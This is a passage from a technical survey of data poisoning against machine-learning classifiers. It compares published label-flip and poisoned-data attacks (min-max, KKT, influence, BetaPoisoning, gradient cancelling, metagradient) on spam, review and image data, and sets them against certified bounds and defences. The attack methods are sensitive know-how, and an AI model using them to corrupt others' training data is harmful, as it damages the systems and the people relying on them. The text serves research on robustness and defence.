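With exact solutions, we can measure how far a heuristic attack falls short of the optimum. On Halfmoons with 5 flips, for example, one could run ALFA or FALFA on the same data, train the same victim model, and count how many fewer test errors the heuristic causes than the optimal attack. Sosnin and colleagues leave using existing attacks inside their solver to future work, so their results don't include this comparison. A heuristic that misses the optimum on even one small instance is not guaranteed to find optimal attacks in general.

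A good score on small instances is much weaker evidence of performance on large ones. In the ridge example, a gradient search from a random start achieves about 80% of the possible damage on average, both on the original problem and on a larger problem made of 20 independent copies of it. But it finds the best attack more than half the time on the original and almost never on the larger problem. In real data the poisoned examples interact, so even the average may not carry over.

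The solved cases also differ from deployed systems in both size and model type. The SGD experiments use linear models, and the largest label-flip budget with a proof is 5% of 100 labels. The same share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels would be 2,500 flips, and attacks on CIFAR-10 usually target deep networks. Heuristics might do relatively worse at that scale because there are more combinations to miss, or better because many different sets of 2,500 flips could be almost equally harmful. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that a relaxed version of their multi-class certificate nearly always agreed with the exact one on Citeseer, but that comparison is possible only where the exact certificate can be computed.

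## Experiments in which a new attack beat the previous best

When a dataset is too large for an exact solver, researchers can still compare attacks. If two attacks on the same victim, with the same data and budget, do different amounts of damage, the weaker one is not optimal. This comparison is valid only if nothing but the attack differs, which is often not the case.

### Film reviews with 3% poison

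An SVM trained on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB to tell positive reviews from negative ones by their words gets 12% of new reviews wrong. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues raised that error to 23% by adding 750 poisoned reviews, equal to 3% of the training set. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang reached 29% with the same number of poisoned reviews in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018).

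Both victims discard suspicious reviews before training, but they use different filters. The 2017 victim is the idealized one described earlier, which knows the true class centres. It measures each review's distance from its class centre, both directly and along the line joining the two centres. Koh and colleagues use five filters fitted to the data with the poison included, as a real defender could do. Two of these correspond to the two distance measures from 2017. The others drop reviews with a high training loss, reviews far from their nearest neighbours, and reviews that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Koh and colleagues run each filter separately on the same poisoned set and score the attack by the smallest increase in error across the five.

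| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Two, around the true class centres | Five, fitted to the poisoned data |
| Threshold | 70th percentile of the clean data | 95th percentile of each class |
| Does the attacker use the test reviews? | No | Yes |
| Test error | 23% | 29% |

The 2018 attacker's task is easier in that the thresholds are looser, the poison can shift the filters, and the attacker sees the test reviews. It is harder in that the poison must also get past three new filters. The two figures are therefore lower bounds on different worst cases, so we can't credit all six extra points to a better solver, and they don't prove that the 2017 attack was suboptimal in its own setting.

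The Enron dataset, which has 4,137 training emails, allows a fairer comparison. An SVM spam classifier has 3% error on it without poison. Koh and colleagues ran the 2017 method on this dataset against all five filters, with better rounding than it originally had. The filter based on training loss limited the attack to 10.0% error. Koh and colleagues' own version of the method reached 23.7% with the same budget and filters.

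### Aiming at a decoy model

The 2017 method avoids the bilevel program by having the attacker maximize the victim's total training loss, including the loss on the poisoned points, instead of the loss on clean data. The victim minimizes the same total loss, and when the loss is convex, the resulting minimax problem is easy to solve. The attacker finds the permitted point on which the current model has the highest loss, adds it, updates the model and repeats.

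This objective misleads the attacker when the model doesn't fit the poison. Suppose that 100 clean examples all have feature 1 and label $+1$, and the attacker adds one example with feature 1 and label $-1$. An SVM with no intercept and $C = 1$ learns $w = 1$ with or without the poisoned example. That example has a loss of 2, so the attacker's objective rises by 2 even though the model doesn't change. A filter that drops high-loss points would also remove the example.

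Koh and colleagues fix this with decoy parameters, which define a model that makes many test errors but still fits the clean training data fairly well. To find them, they take test examples on which the clean model has a high loss, flip their labels, add several copies to the training set and train a model on the result. Min-max, the improved version of the 2017 method, then adds only points that have a low loss under the decoy. These points pull the victim model towards the decoy, and once it gets there, the loss filter doesn't remove them.

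The KKT attack uses the decoy more directly. The decoy is the victim's trained model exactly when the gradient of the training loss is zero there. The clean data's contribution to that gradient is fixed for a given decoy, so the attacker needs poisoned points whose gradients cancel it. For an SVM with convex filters, finding these points is a convex problem once the attacker has chosen how many to put in each class. The attacker solves it for a range of class splits and decoys, retrains on each result, and keeps the one with the highest test error.

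The ridge example with one clean and one poisoned point shows why this helps. The poisoned feature $x$ produces the weight $w$ exactly when

$$w x^2 + x + 2w - 1 = 0.$$

For a decoy of $w = -0.1$, one solution is $x \approx 1.39$, and the damage is 1.21. A bad starting point can't leave the attacker stuck at $x = -10$, because this attack doesn't search by following a gradient.

The attacker cannot reach a decoy of $w = -0.3$, because the equation then has no real solution. She can still choose $x \approx 1.67$, which brings the gradient closest to zero. Retraining then gives $w \approx -0.14$ and damage of 1.30, more than the attack that hit its modest target exactly. Koh and colleagues also found on real data that aiming at an unattainable decoy sometimes beat reaching an easier one. The maximum damage in this example is 1.40, at $w \approx -0.18$, so the attacker still has to guess a good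 decoy. With one weight she can try every decoy, but the Enron model has 5,116 weights, and the label-flipping recipe offers only a small family of candidates.

### Three solvers on the same spam data

Koh and colleagues also improved the standard gradient attack, which they call the influence attack. It moves the poisoned points along the gradient of the test loss, as Biggio and colleagues did with a single point. Their main improvement rests on a theorem about two-class SVMs and logistic regression. If the filters allow a convex set of points in each class and the attacker can use fractional copies, then any model that a poisoned set can produce can also be produced with copies of just two points, one per class.

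An attacker can replace several poisoned points with copies of a single point, which is easiest to see with the hinge loss. A point with label $y$ and a positive loss contributes $-yx$ to the gradient, so three such points in one class contribute the same as three copies of their average. The average also has a positive loss and passes any convex filter that the three points pass. A 3% attack on Enron adds 124 emails, so choosing each one separately means searching over about 634,000 word counts. Using copies of two emails, one for each class, reduces this to 10,232. Repeated points also get past the nearest-neighbour filter, because each copy has close neighbours.

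The theorem doesn't account for word counts having to be whole numbers, so the attacks round the poisoned counts at random. All three attacks in the table use 3% poison. The second column of errors is for an attacker who can't see the test emails and optimizes against the training emails instead.

| Attack | Error, test emails known | Error, test emails unknown | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
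| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 17,000 seconds |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 1,700 seconds |

The influence attack is the only one that works on the attacker's bilevel problem directly. It comes last in every column, even though it ran on a graphics processor while the other two ran on two processor cores. It spends most of its time on calculations with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. The time for min-max is somewhat misleading, because min-max had already reached 23.0% when it finished its first decoy after 28 minutes.

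The test set has only 1,035 emails. Min-max leads the influence attack by about 56 emails but leads the KKT attack by about 12, too few to settle whether min-max or KKT is better on spam in general.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on what the attacker knows. Koh and colleagues built the attacks for one strength of the SVM's penalty on large weights, then trained victims with a penalty ten times smaller. Against the filter that uses distance from the class centre, the error caused by the influence attack fell below 10%, while the error caused by min-max stayed at 22%. When the victim trained with a single pass of SGD or used logistic loss, all three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage.

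Removing the improvements one at a time shows where the influence attack gets its strength. Without the better rounding it lost a few percentage points. When its poisoned points were also free to spread out, the loss filter and the filter for unusual patterns removed many of them, and the error under those filters stayed at or below 11%. An older comparison on image data in the 2017 study gave gradient search a similar result. The gradient attack seemed to get stuck in local minima and did less damage than the min-max method. (In a footnote, Steinhardt and colleagues report that Mei and Zhu have acknowledged that their claim of convexity was wrong.)

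### A heuristic that never trains the victim

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, ask whether attackers of linear classifiers need the bilevel program. In their method, BetaPoisoning, the attacker picks two classes and places points labeled as one class where examples of the other are densest. She measures density by adding up each candidate point's similarity to a sample of examples from the other class. Because she makes each poisoned image by blending a few real ones, she chooses only the blending weights, not all 784 pixel values. The attacker doesn't need the victim's training set or model parameters, and she never retrains the model.

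The group compared this heuristic with published bilevel attacks on SVMs and logistic regression, using pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each pair of digits, they drew 400 training images, 1,000 validation images for the attacker and 1,000 held-out test images. They averaged the results over five runs. On SVMs, the heuristic lowered accuracy about as much as the bilevel attack, and sometimes more when the victim had a weak penalty on large weights. It was much faster, and its speed advantage for logistic regression was larger on CIFAR-10 than on digits.

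This result is surprising because a figure in the same paper shows that, on artificial data with two features, the damage is highest in a corner far from the dense region where BetaPoisoning puts its points. The heuristic maximizes something other than the damage, which the bilevel solver tries to maximize directly, yet the two attacks do about equally well on images. Either many different places for the poison do similar damage, or the bilevel solver stops well short of the best place.

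The ridge example is consistent with both explanations. A copy of the clean example with its label flipped does damage of 1.0, which is more than the 0.80 that gradient ascent reaches from almost half of its random starts and less than the 1.40 it reaches from the others.

Where the heuristic did better, the bilevel solver had not found the attack that lowers test accuracy most. This doesn't prove that the solver missed the optimum of its own objective, because it maximizes the loss on validation images, and one attack can raise that loss more than another while causing fewer errors.

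Cinà and colleagues find that a weaker penalty makes victims easier to poison, while Koh and colleagues find on Enron that a stronger penalty does. The two settings differ in training set size and filtering, and both differences probably matter. Cinà and colleagues train on a few hundred unfiltered images with 784 or 3,072 features each, so a weakly penalized model can fit every poisoned point. Koh and colleagues train on thousands of filtered emails, where a strong penalty stops the model from fitting both the poisoned and the clean data. The ranking of two attacks may therefore depend on the penalty used to compare them.

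### Neural networks

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that earlier attacks on overall accuracy were hard to compare. The eight attacks they list were tested on training sets of 100 to 60,000 examples, with poisoning budgets of 3% to 40%. Some attackers know the test set, some only the training data and the victim's procedure, and some only the training data. Attacks that generate poisoned points one at a time also become too slow for large models.

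With the share of poison fixed at 3%, Lu and colleagues found that two gradient-based attacks on handwritten 1s and 7s weakened as the training set grew. The number of examples alone doesn't protect the victim, because if the loss is an average, duplicating every clean and poisoned example leaves the trained model unchanged. New clean examples do give the victim more information, but the attacks may also have weakened because their searches do worse with more points to place. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that large training sets are safe.

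Their own attack treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first, and it alternates between improving the poison and training the victim. Simply taking turns with gradient steps wouldn't work. In the ridge example, the error on the clean example depends on $w$ but not directly on $x$, so with $w$ held fixed the attacker's gradient is zero everywhere. Lu and colleagues use the total gradient, which includes the victim's response:

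$$\frac{dF}{dx} = -\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x\, \partial w} \left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}.$$

In the ridge example at $x = -2$, where $w = \tfrac12$, the three factors are $-2$, $\tfrac{1}{12}$ and $-1$. Multiplying them and applying the minus sign gives $-\tfrac16$, the same slope found earlier by differentiating the value function. For a network, the middle factor is the inverse of a huge matrix, and the attack approximates the effect of that inverse without computing it.

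Lu and colleagues train a second network to turn clean examples into poisoned ones, so the attacker adjusts that network's weights and can produce tens of thousands of poisoned points at once. They report that their attack was much stronger than earlier attacks on neural networks and ran at least ten times faster. Label flips and the min-max approach, which do well against linear models, had little effect on neural networks.

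Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, went further by differentiating through the whole training run. Suppose a model's only weight starts at $w = 0$ and each of two training steps moves it halfway towards the poisoned value $z$. The weight ends at $\tfrac34 z$, so its gradient with respect to $z$ is $\tfrac34$. Their method computes this gradient by working from the last step to the first. The last step contributes $\tfrac12$. The first step also contributes $\tfrac12$, but the last step halves this to $\tfrac14$.

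Working backwards requires the model's state at every step, and storing every state takes too much memory. Engstrom and colleagues store some of the states and rerun training from them to recover the rest. For 1,936 training steps, storing on the order of 88 states would mean running training about three times. The gradient is exact for the training run the attacker simulates, including its random choices, and the method doesn't require training to reach a minimum.

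Even exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless with standard training procedures, because the damage varied too erratically as the data changed. The group therefore searched for training settings under which the final weights respond smoothly to changes in the data. Helpful adjustments included widening the network, replacing one kind of pooling layer with average pooling, and scaling down the final output.

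The experiment used CIFAR-10 with 40,000 training images, of which the attacker could replace 1,000, or 2.5%. Each step of the search trained a new network from random weights on a newly shuffled training set. The attacker optimized against 10,000 validation images, and the reported accuracy comes from 10,000 others. The attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean images.

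Under the same rules, the strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. Like the KKT attack, it chooses a bad model and then looks for poisoned data that makes the gradient zero at that model. Its inventors had reported a larger drop, which Engstrom and colleagues attribute to poisoned images with pixel values outside the valid range.

The network in this test was trained with the smoother settings, which an attacker can't make a victim use. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put the same 1,000 images into the training set of a standard network, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. That 10.2-point drop is the measured damage under ordinary training, while the larger figure applies to settings that few people would use.

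### When a reported figure is a lower bound

An attack's damage is a lower bound on the worst case only if it is measured on a newly trained victim model. Lu and colleagues use a warm start in their search, carrying the victim's weights over from one version of the poison to the next, so the damage to that model is not a lower bound. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the victim at every step.

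The attack must also follow the rules assumed for the reported figure. An image with impossible pixel values doesn't count against a victim that accepts only valid images, and an email can't contain 2.4 copies of a word. "3% poison" can mean either adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data or replacing 3% of that data. Koh and colleagues add 750 reviews to 25,000, so poison makes up 2.9% of the resulting training set. An attacker who replaces 3% of the data also removes 750 clean reviews. The difference is small at 3%, but adding 30% makes poison only 23% of the training set.

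Koh and colleagues' 23.7% error on Enron is a valid lower bound on the worst case for an attacker who knows the 1,035 test emails in advance and wants errors on those emails. For an attacker who wants errors on email in general, the relevant figure is the 19.0% obtained without using the test emails.

Selecting and scoring attacks on the same test set inflates the measured error rate, as does selecting and scoring them on the same victims. Suppose 100 poisoned sets would each cause 20% errors on new email. Measured on 1,035 emails, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest of the 100 measured rates would be about 23%. That bias of about 3 points is larger than the gap between the KKT and min-max attacks in the table.

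When training is random, the best result among several seeds isn't typical. Cinà and colleagues report means over their five runs, and Engstrom and colleagues report the result of one search.

### What a failed attack shows

The CIFAR-10 result also shows why a weak attack is poor evidence of how well a network resists poisoning. Before 2025, someone could have run Gradient Cancelling on that network, seen accuracy fall by less than a point, and concluded that the network tolerates 2.5% poison. Engstrom and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 14 points on the same network with the same budget.

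A newer attack can also be weaker than an older one. With 30% poison on handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and colleagues' influence attack raised the error by only 1.1 points, or by 7.5 points when they refitted the filters as the poison changed. Steinhardt and colleagues had already raised the error by 39 points on the same digits, against filters fitted to the poisoned data.

The 2017 attack by Steinhardt and colleagues works by moving the victim's filter. Enough poison shifts the estimated centre of a class, which rotates the line along which the filter measures how unusual an example is. The attacker can then place points far outside the region that the original filter would have allowed. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the best attack of this type needs at most four distinct points, and they used a specialized solver to find them. Koh and colleagues suggest that their own attack did worse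 because of poor step sizes or starting points, or because gradient search is ill suited to so much poison.

If the influence attack had been the only one available, 30% poison would have looked almost harmless.

### How far the winner is from the optimum

If two attacks under the same rules do damage $V_{\text{old}} < V_{\text{new}}$, the old attack achieves at most $V_{\text{old}}/V_{\text{new}}$ of the maximum possible damage $V^*$, because $V_{\text{new}} \le V^*$. By this bound, Gradient Cancelling achieves at most about 7% of the possible damage on CIFAR-10. On Enron, the influence attack raises the error by 15.4 points and min-max by 20.8, so the influence attack achieves at most 74%.

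The same reasoning doesn't set such a limit for the new attack. A network with 92% accuracy can't lose more than 92 points, so the 14-point drop is at least 15% of the worst case and might be nearly all of it. Narrowing that range requires a stronger attack or a proven upper bound on the damage. The 2017 study gives such bounds for its idealized filters, but on text the bounds are well above the damage its attacks achieve.

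Two attacks with similar results don't narrow the range much either. The KKT and min-max attacks both end near 23% on Enron, but they take their decoys from the same recipe. If that recipe never produces the most harmful model the attacker could reach, both attacks miss it. For simplicity, Engstrom and colleagues have their attacker replace the first 1,000 images in the training set. An attacker who may choose which images to replace can do at least as much damage.

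## Upper bounds on what any attack can do

A better attack can only raise the lower bound on the worst case. Lowering the upper bound requires a certificate, usually from a relaxation of the attacker's problem. Exact solvers relax the problem branch by branch until the two bounds meet, but this works only on small problems. The bounds in this section cover thousands of examples but are looser.

### Giving the attacker the victim's objective

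Steinhardt and colleagues derive both their certified bounds and their attack from the same minimax problem, in which the attacker maximizes the total training loss that the victim minimizes.

Let $\bar L(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ on the $n$ clean training examples, and $\ell(w; z)$ its loss on a single example $z$. The attacker adds a set $P$ of $\epsilon n$ examples, all from the set $\mathcal{S}$ that the victim's filter lets through. The damage is the loss on new data, and the derivation assumes that this is close to $\bar L(w)$, which requires a model that doesn't overfit. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only increase the total:

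$$\bar L(w) \;\le\; \bar L(w) + \frac1n \sum_{z \in P} \ell(w; z).$$

The right-hand side is the victim's own training objective if the filter removes no clean data. This other assumption is substantial, because each filter's threshold in the experiments is at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so a real victim would discard at least 30% of the clean examples. The bound relies on the remaining examples producing nearly the same model.

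Under both assumptions, the worst-case damage is at most

$$M = \max_{P \subseteq \mathcal{S}} \; \min_w \Big[\bar L(w) + \frac1n \sum_{z \in P} \ell(w; z)\Big].$$

Here the attacker moves first and the victim picks the best model for that poison. If we swap the maximum and the minimum, the attacker sees the model before choosing the poison, which can only help her. For a fixed model, each poisoned example adds its loss independently of the others, so her best choice is $\epsilon n$ copies of the permitted example with the highest loss. Therefore

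$$M \le \min_w U(w), \qquad U(w) = \bar L(w) + \epsilon \max_{z \in \mathcal{S}} \ell(w; z).$$

Every model $w$ gives a valid bound $U(w)$, so a search that stops early still returns a certificate.

Suppose there are ten clean examples, all with feature 1 and label $+1$, and the filter admits any feature between $-2$ and 2 with either label. The victim trains a one-weight SVM with no intercept and no penalty. The highest loss that a permitted example can have is $1 + 2|w|$, so

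$$U(w) = \max(0, 1-w) + \epsilon\,(1 + 2|w|).$$

With three poisoned examples, $\epsilon = 0.3$. The model $w = 0$ gives a bound of 1.3, and the lowest bound is 0.9, from $w = 1$. But each poisoned example pulls on the weight with a strength of at most 2, for a total of 6, against 10 from the clean examples. The weight therefore never falls below 1, the loss on the clean data stays at 0, and the whole bound of 0.9 is loss on the poisoned examples.

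With six poisoned examples, the best bound is 1.6, at $w = 0$. If the attacker gives all six the feature 1.7 and the label $-1$, their combined pull is 10.2, and training ends at $w \approx -0.59$. The model fits the poison perfectly and has a loss of 1.59 on the clean data, almost equal to the bound. The bound is tight when the victim fits the poison and loose when the poison doesn't change the victim.

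### The attack that comes with the bound

Steinhardt and colleagues minimize $U$ with the alternating search from their attack. Each round adds the highest-loss example and then updates the model. Each round's model $w$ gives a valid bound $U(w)$, and the algorithm keeps the smallest one. The added poisoned examples together form the candidate attack used in their experiments.

The victim's total loss under this attack is a lower bound on $M$, and the smallest $U(w)$ is an upper bound. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the two differ by at most the learning algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its sequence of models does per round than the best single model chosen in hindsight. For standard algorithms, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned examples grows. The guarantee covers only the total loss. In the example with three poisoned points, the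 most extreme attack (feature 2, label $-1$) reaches a total loss of exactly 0.9 but does no damage.

On two image datasets, the damage done by the attack also comes close to the bound. One dataset contains 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s. The other, Dogfish, contains 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. Except at small budgets, the victim fits the poison almost perfectly, so its loss on the clean data is close to the bound. The bound stays below 0.1 even with 30% poison. It also limits the error rate, because a misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. The certified error on Dogfish is at most 10%, and no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset.

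On text, the upper bound is far above what the attack achieves. The Enron emails have 5,166 distinct words and the IMDB reviews have 89,527, and a valid poisoned text needs whole-number word counts, so finding the one with the highest loss is an integer program. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped the whole-number requirement to compute the upper bound. The attack had to use valid texts, so they used an approximate integer solver on Enron and random rounding on IMDB, which was too large for the solver. Either the relaxation or the approximate attack could account for the gap.

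The bound requires a convex loss because its derivation assumes that the victim's model minimizes the total loss. With a neural network, the attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum instead. Calculating the bound also requires the clean data, which the operator of a deployed system may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the bound to compare defences at the design stage.

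### Models that too little poison cannot produce

Another kind of bound limits which trained models an attacker can produce. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) compute, for a given target model $w$, a share of poison below which no poisoned set can make training return $w$. They also develop Gradient Cancelling, the attack that later did little damage in Engstrom and colleagues' test.

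Training can stop at $w$ only if the gradient there is zero. Let $g_0$ be the average gradient at $w$ on the clean data and $g_p$ the average gradient on the poison. With poison equal to a share $\epsilon$ of the clean data, the condition is

$$g_0 + \epsilon\, g_p = 0.$$

If we multiply both sides by $w$, each example contributes a single number. In logistic regression, an example with margin $t$ contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$. This is positive when the model gets the example wrong and close to zero when the model fits it very well. The lowest possible value is about $-0.278$, at a margin of about 1.28. So if $w \cdot g_0$ is positive, the poison has to cancel it with contributions no lower than $-0.278$ each, and

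$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \tau(w) = \frac{w \cdot g_0}{0.278}.$$

Computing $\tau$ takes one pass over the clean data and no training. For two classes and unrestricted features, Lu and colleagues prove that poison above the threshold is also enough to produce the target model. They tested this on a small artificial dataset with target models that misclassify every clean point. Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the share of poison reached $\tau$. Least-squares regression has no such threshold. If features and labels are unrestricted, any positive share of poison can produce any target model, because a single example's gradient can be as large as the attacker likes.

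The threshold applies to one target model, and another model may do the same harm for less poison. Suppose all the clean examples have feature 1 and label $+1$, and the victim is a logistic regression with one weight. Any negative weight misclassifies every clean example:

| Target weight | Clean examples misclassified | Poison needed, as a share of the clean data |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 100% | 263% |
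| $-0.1$ | 100% | 19% |
| $-0.01$ | 100% | 1.8% |

With 1,000 clean examples, the attacker needs 19 poisoned ones, each with label $-1$ and a feature of about 95. Someone who computed the threshold only for $w = -1$ might conclude that she needs more than twice as much poison as clean data. A smaller target weight would take even less poison, with even larger features.

The 1.8% threshold assumes that the attacker can use any feature value. If no feature may exceed 1, reaching the target $-0.01$ takes slightly more poison than there is clean data. The threshold is still a valid minimum, but it is far below the amount needed.

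The same thing happens on real data. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues used a target model that is 70.9 points less accurate than the clean one. Its threshold is 115% by the two-class formula and roughly 29% by the version they prove for ten classes. With 10% poison, far below either threshold, Gradient Cancelling did not reach the target, but it still lowered accuracy by 63.8 points. Some of that drop came from images with pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels to the range of the training set, the drop was 26.8 points.

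Bounding every attack this way would require finding the smallest threshold among all sufficiently harmful models, which is again the outer problem. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this search may not be computationally feasible.

### Votes from separate parts of the data

Changing the learner can make the bound easy to compute. Partition voting, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, splits the training set into parts that share no examples, trains a classifier on each part and predicts by majority vote. For label-flipping attacks, the method sorts the examples without using their labels before splitting them, so a flip can't move an example to another part. One flipped label therefore affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote.

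If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, each changed vote can narrow the lead by at most 2. The prediction therefore survives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

label flips, or sometimes one fewer, depending on how the method breaks ties. Four votes against one, for example, guarantee one flip.

This formula assumes the worst case, that a single flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote, so a large certificate requires many parts. Even when all the classifiers agree, 10 of them can guarantee a prediction against at most 5 flips, and 1,000 against at most 500. But with 1,000 parts, each classifier trains on only 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

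EnsembleCert, the main method of *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replaces the assumption with a calculation of how many flips within each classifier's part would change its vote to each class. Suppose that five classifiers vote between two classes, and the four in the majority would change their votes after 6, 9, 10 and 14 flips. The attacker needs two more votes, which takes at least 6 + 9 = 15 flips, so the prediction survives any 14 flips, instead of the 1 guaranteed under the assumption.

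With more than two classes, the attacker can also move a vote from the winner to a third class, which may take fewer changes to the training data but narrows the lead by 1 instead of 2. The method then has to choose at most one option per classifier so that the lead disappears with the fewest changes in total. This is a knapsack problem, which is hard when the numbers are large, but here each option narrows the lead by only 0, 1 or 2 votes, so the time to solve it grows only with the square of the number of parts.

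For the CIFAR-10 test images that the ensemble classifies correctly, EnsembleCert guaranteed a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, so the guarantee was about 26.5% larger with a hundredth of the classifiers. On handwritten digits it guaranteed 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With many parts, a single flip is often enough to change a vote, as the old certificate assumes, so the new certificate equals the old one.

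These figures are for classifiers that are infinitely wide networks trained with squared error and a strong penalty. With a weak penalty, using more parts helped at first. In the multi-class case, counting the flips that force a vote to a particular class is NP-hard, so the method uses upper and lower bounds on that count, which are nearly equal in the experiments.

### Intervals around the weights

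For a learner trained by ordinary gradient descent, interval methods such as Abstract Gradient Training can bound the weights an attacker might produce. They keep a lower and an upper limit for each weight. At every training step, they compute the smallest and largest possible gradients, given those limits and the permitted changes to the data, and update the limits. A test prediction is certified if it stays the same for all weights within the final limits.

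The method is valid because it never excludes a weight that the attacker could reach. It becomes loose because it includes many that she can't. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, which starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards a data value $z$, so that the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \tfrac12 (w - z).$$

The attacker may set $z$ anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The weight converges to whatever value she picks, so any two possible final weights differ by at most 0.2.

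The interval calculation treats the two appearances of $w$ in the update as if they could take different values. To find the lowest possible new weight, it subtracts the gradient at the highest current weight from the lowest current weight. Each step therefore multiplies the interval's width by 1.5, where the true range of weights would shrink by half, and the uncertainty about $z$ adds another 0.1. The width after $k$ steps is $0.2\,(1.5^k - 1)$, which is 0.1 after one step, 1.3 after five and 11.3 after ten. By then the interval contains weights of both signs and can't certify anything.

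The intervals also don't record which examples the attacker poisoned in earlier batches, so a bound that handles each step separately has to allow her the full budget in every batch. Solving a small optimization problem at each step tightens the intervals but still doesn't carry this information forward. Sosnin and colleagues avoid this by putting all the steps in one program, which is why their exact method works only on small problems.

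*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports that interval bounds become vacuous within a few training steps, especially with many classes. The bounds also gave no guarantee on Sosnin and colleagues' small datasets. Larger datasets help because ten poisoned examples can shift the average gradient of a batch of 10,000 much less than that of a batch of 20.

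### Two-sided estimates for one target

The bounds so far limit the damage an attack can do at a given budget. Gupta and colleagues instead bound the budget needed, which in their case is the smallest number $r$ of label flips for one target.

The lower bound is the sum of exact solutions for separate parts of the training set, which is split randomly into between 20 and 1,000 parts. The upper bound is the smallest number of original labels that any of ten classifiers gets wrong after training with extra copies of the target.

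The table gives averages over all test points for two of the 15 datasets. The gap is the upper bound minus the lower bound.

| | Handwritten digits (0 or 4) | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 1,404 | 80,136 |
| Average lower bound | 0.03 | 87.19 |
| Average upper bound | 10.79 | 2,542.06 |
| Gap in flips | 10.76 | 2,454.87 |
| Gap as a share of the labels | 0.77% | 3.06% |
| Upper bound divided by lower bound | 360 | 29 |

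On the census data, for example, the gap between the bounds is $2{,}542.06 - 87.19 = 2{,}454.87$ flips, or 3.06% of the 80,136 labels. The true average lies between 0.11% and 3.17% of the labels. Judged by the ratio of the upper bound to the lower, the digits have the worse estimate, but only because their lower bound is almost zero. An attacker on the digits needs at most about 11 flips on average, which is precise enough for many purposes.

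The lower bounds behind the census average of 87 are also very uneven. The bound is 0 for about 85% of the test points and above 500 for 5%, so the average among points with a nonzero bound is around 580.

Splitting the data makes most of the lower bounds zero. Three points on a line with labels $+1$, $-1$, $+1$ need one flip before a linear classifier can fit them, but if each point is in a different part, each part needs none. More features make the problem worse, because a linear classifier with 768 features can fit any labels on up to 769 points, unless the points are arranged in some special way. One of the film-review datasets has 6,920 examples with 768 features each, so even with 20 parts, each part has 346 examples. The lower bound there is 0.00, and it would be about 0 whatever the true $r$ was.

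By the same argument, the lower bound should be near zero on an emotion dataset with 11,678 examples and 768 features, but Gupta and colleagues report an average of 560. One possible explanation is that many texts share the same features but have different labels. Another is that the solver stopped before reaching the optimum on some parts. If so, the total isn't a valid lower bound, because the best answer found on a part may be higher than the true minimum.

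The upper bounds count labels that no good linear classifier would fit even without an attack, because the definition of $r$ requires the classifier to fit every training label. On the census data, nearly 60% of test points have an upper bound of about 3% of the labels, which suggests that much of the 2,542 is ordinary noise and has little to do with the target. This also helps explain why retraining on the flipped labels so rarely gave the attacker's label. The likelihood that it did was only 0.17 on the digits, about half the likelihood on the census data.

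### A certificate covers only the learner it describes

The guarantee of 219 flips on CIFAR-10 applies only to a majority vote among ten classifiers. A single network trained on all 50,000 images may be more or less robust.

Suppose a learner returns the average of nine data points, all equal to 1. If an attacker changes one of them to 900, the average rises to about 101. A second learner splits the points into three groups of three, averages each group and returns the median of the three averages. Changing one point can affect only one group, so this learner still returns 1. A proof that the second learner tolerates one changed point doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do to the first.

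A modified learner can also be weaker than the original. In the EnsembleCert experiments on handwritten 1s and 7s, a single kernel regression trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy close to 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble of the same model had fallen to 0.

Modified learners can also be less accurate. Lu and colleagues tested partition voting on all ten digits with a small convolutional network. The network reached 99.1% accuracy when trained on all the data, but a vote among networks trained on separate parts of the data reached 95.5% with 1,200 parts and 93.2% with 3,000. Without the vote, a Gradient Cancelling attack with 0.8% poison lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The defence therefore lowered accuracy more than the attack did, although a stronger attack may exist. An operator who decides against the vote for this reason also gives up the certificate.

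A small change in the learner can invalidate a certificate. Steinhardt and colleagues' 7% limit on the digits holds only for a filter that uses the true class centres. Their 30% attack defeated the filter fitted to the poisoned data by moving it, and with that filter they could certify the digits only for up to 5% poison.

### Why the gap doesn't show which side is loose

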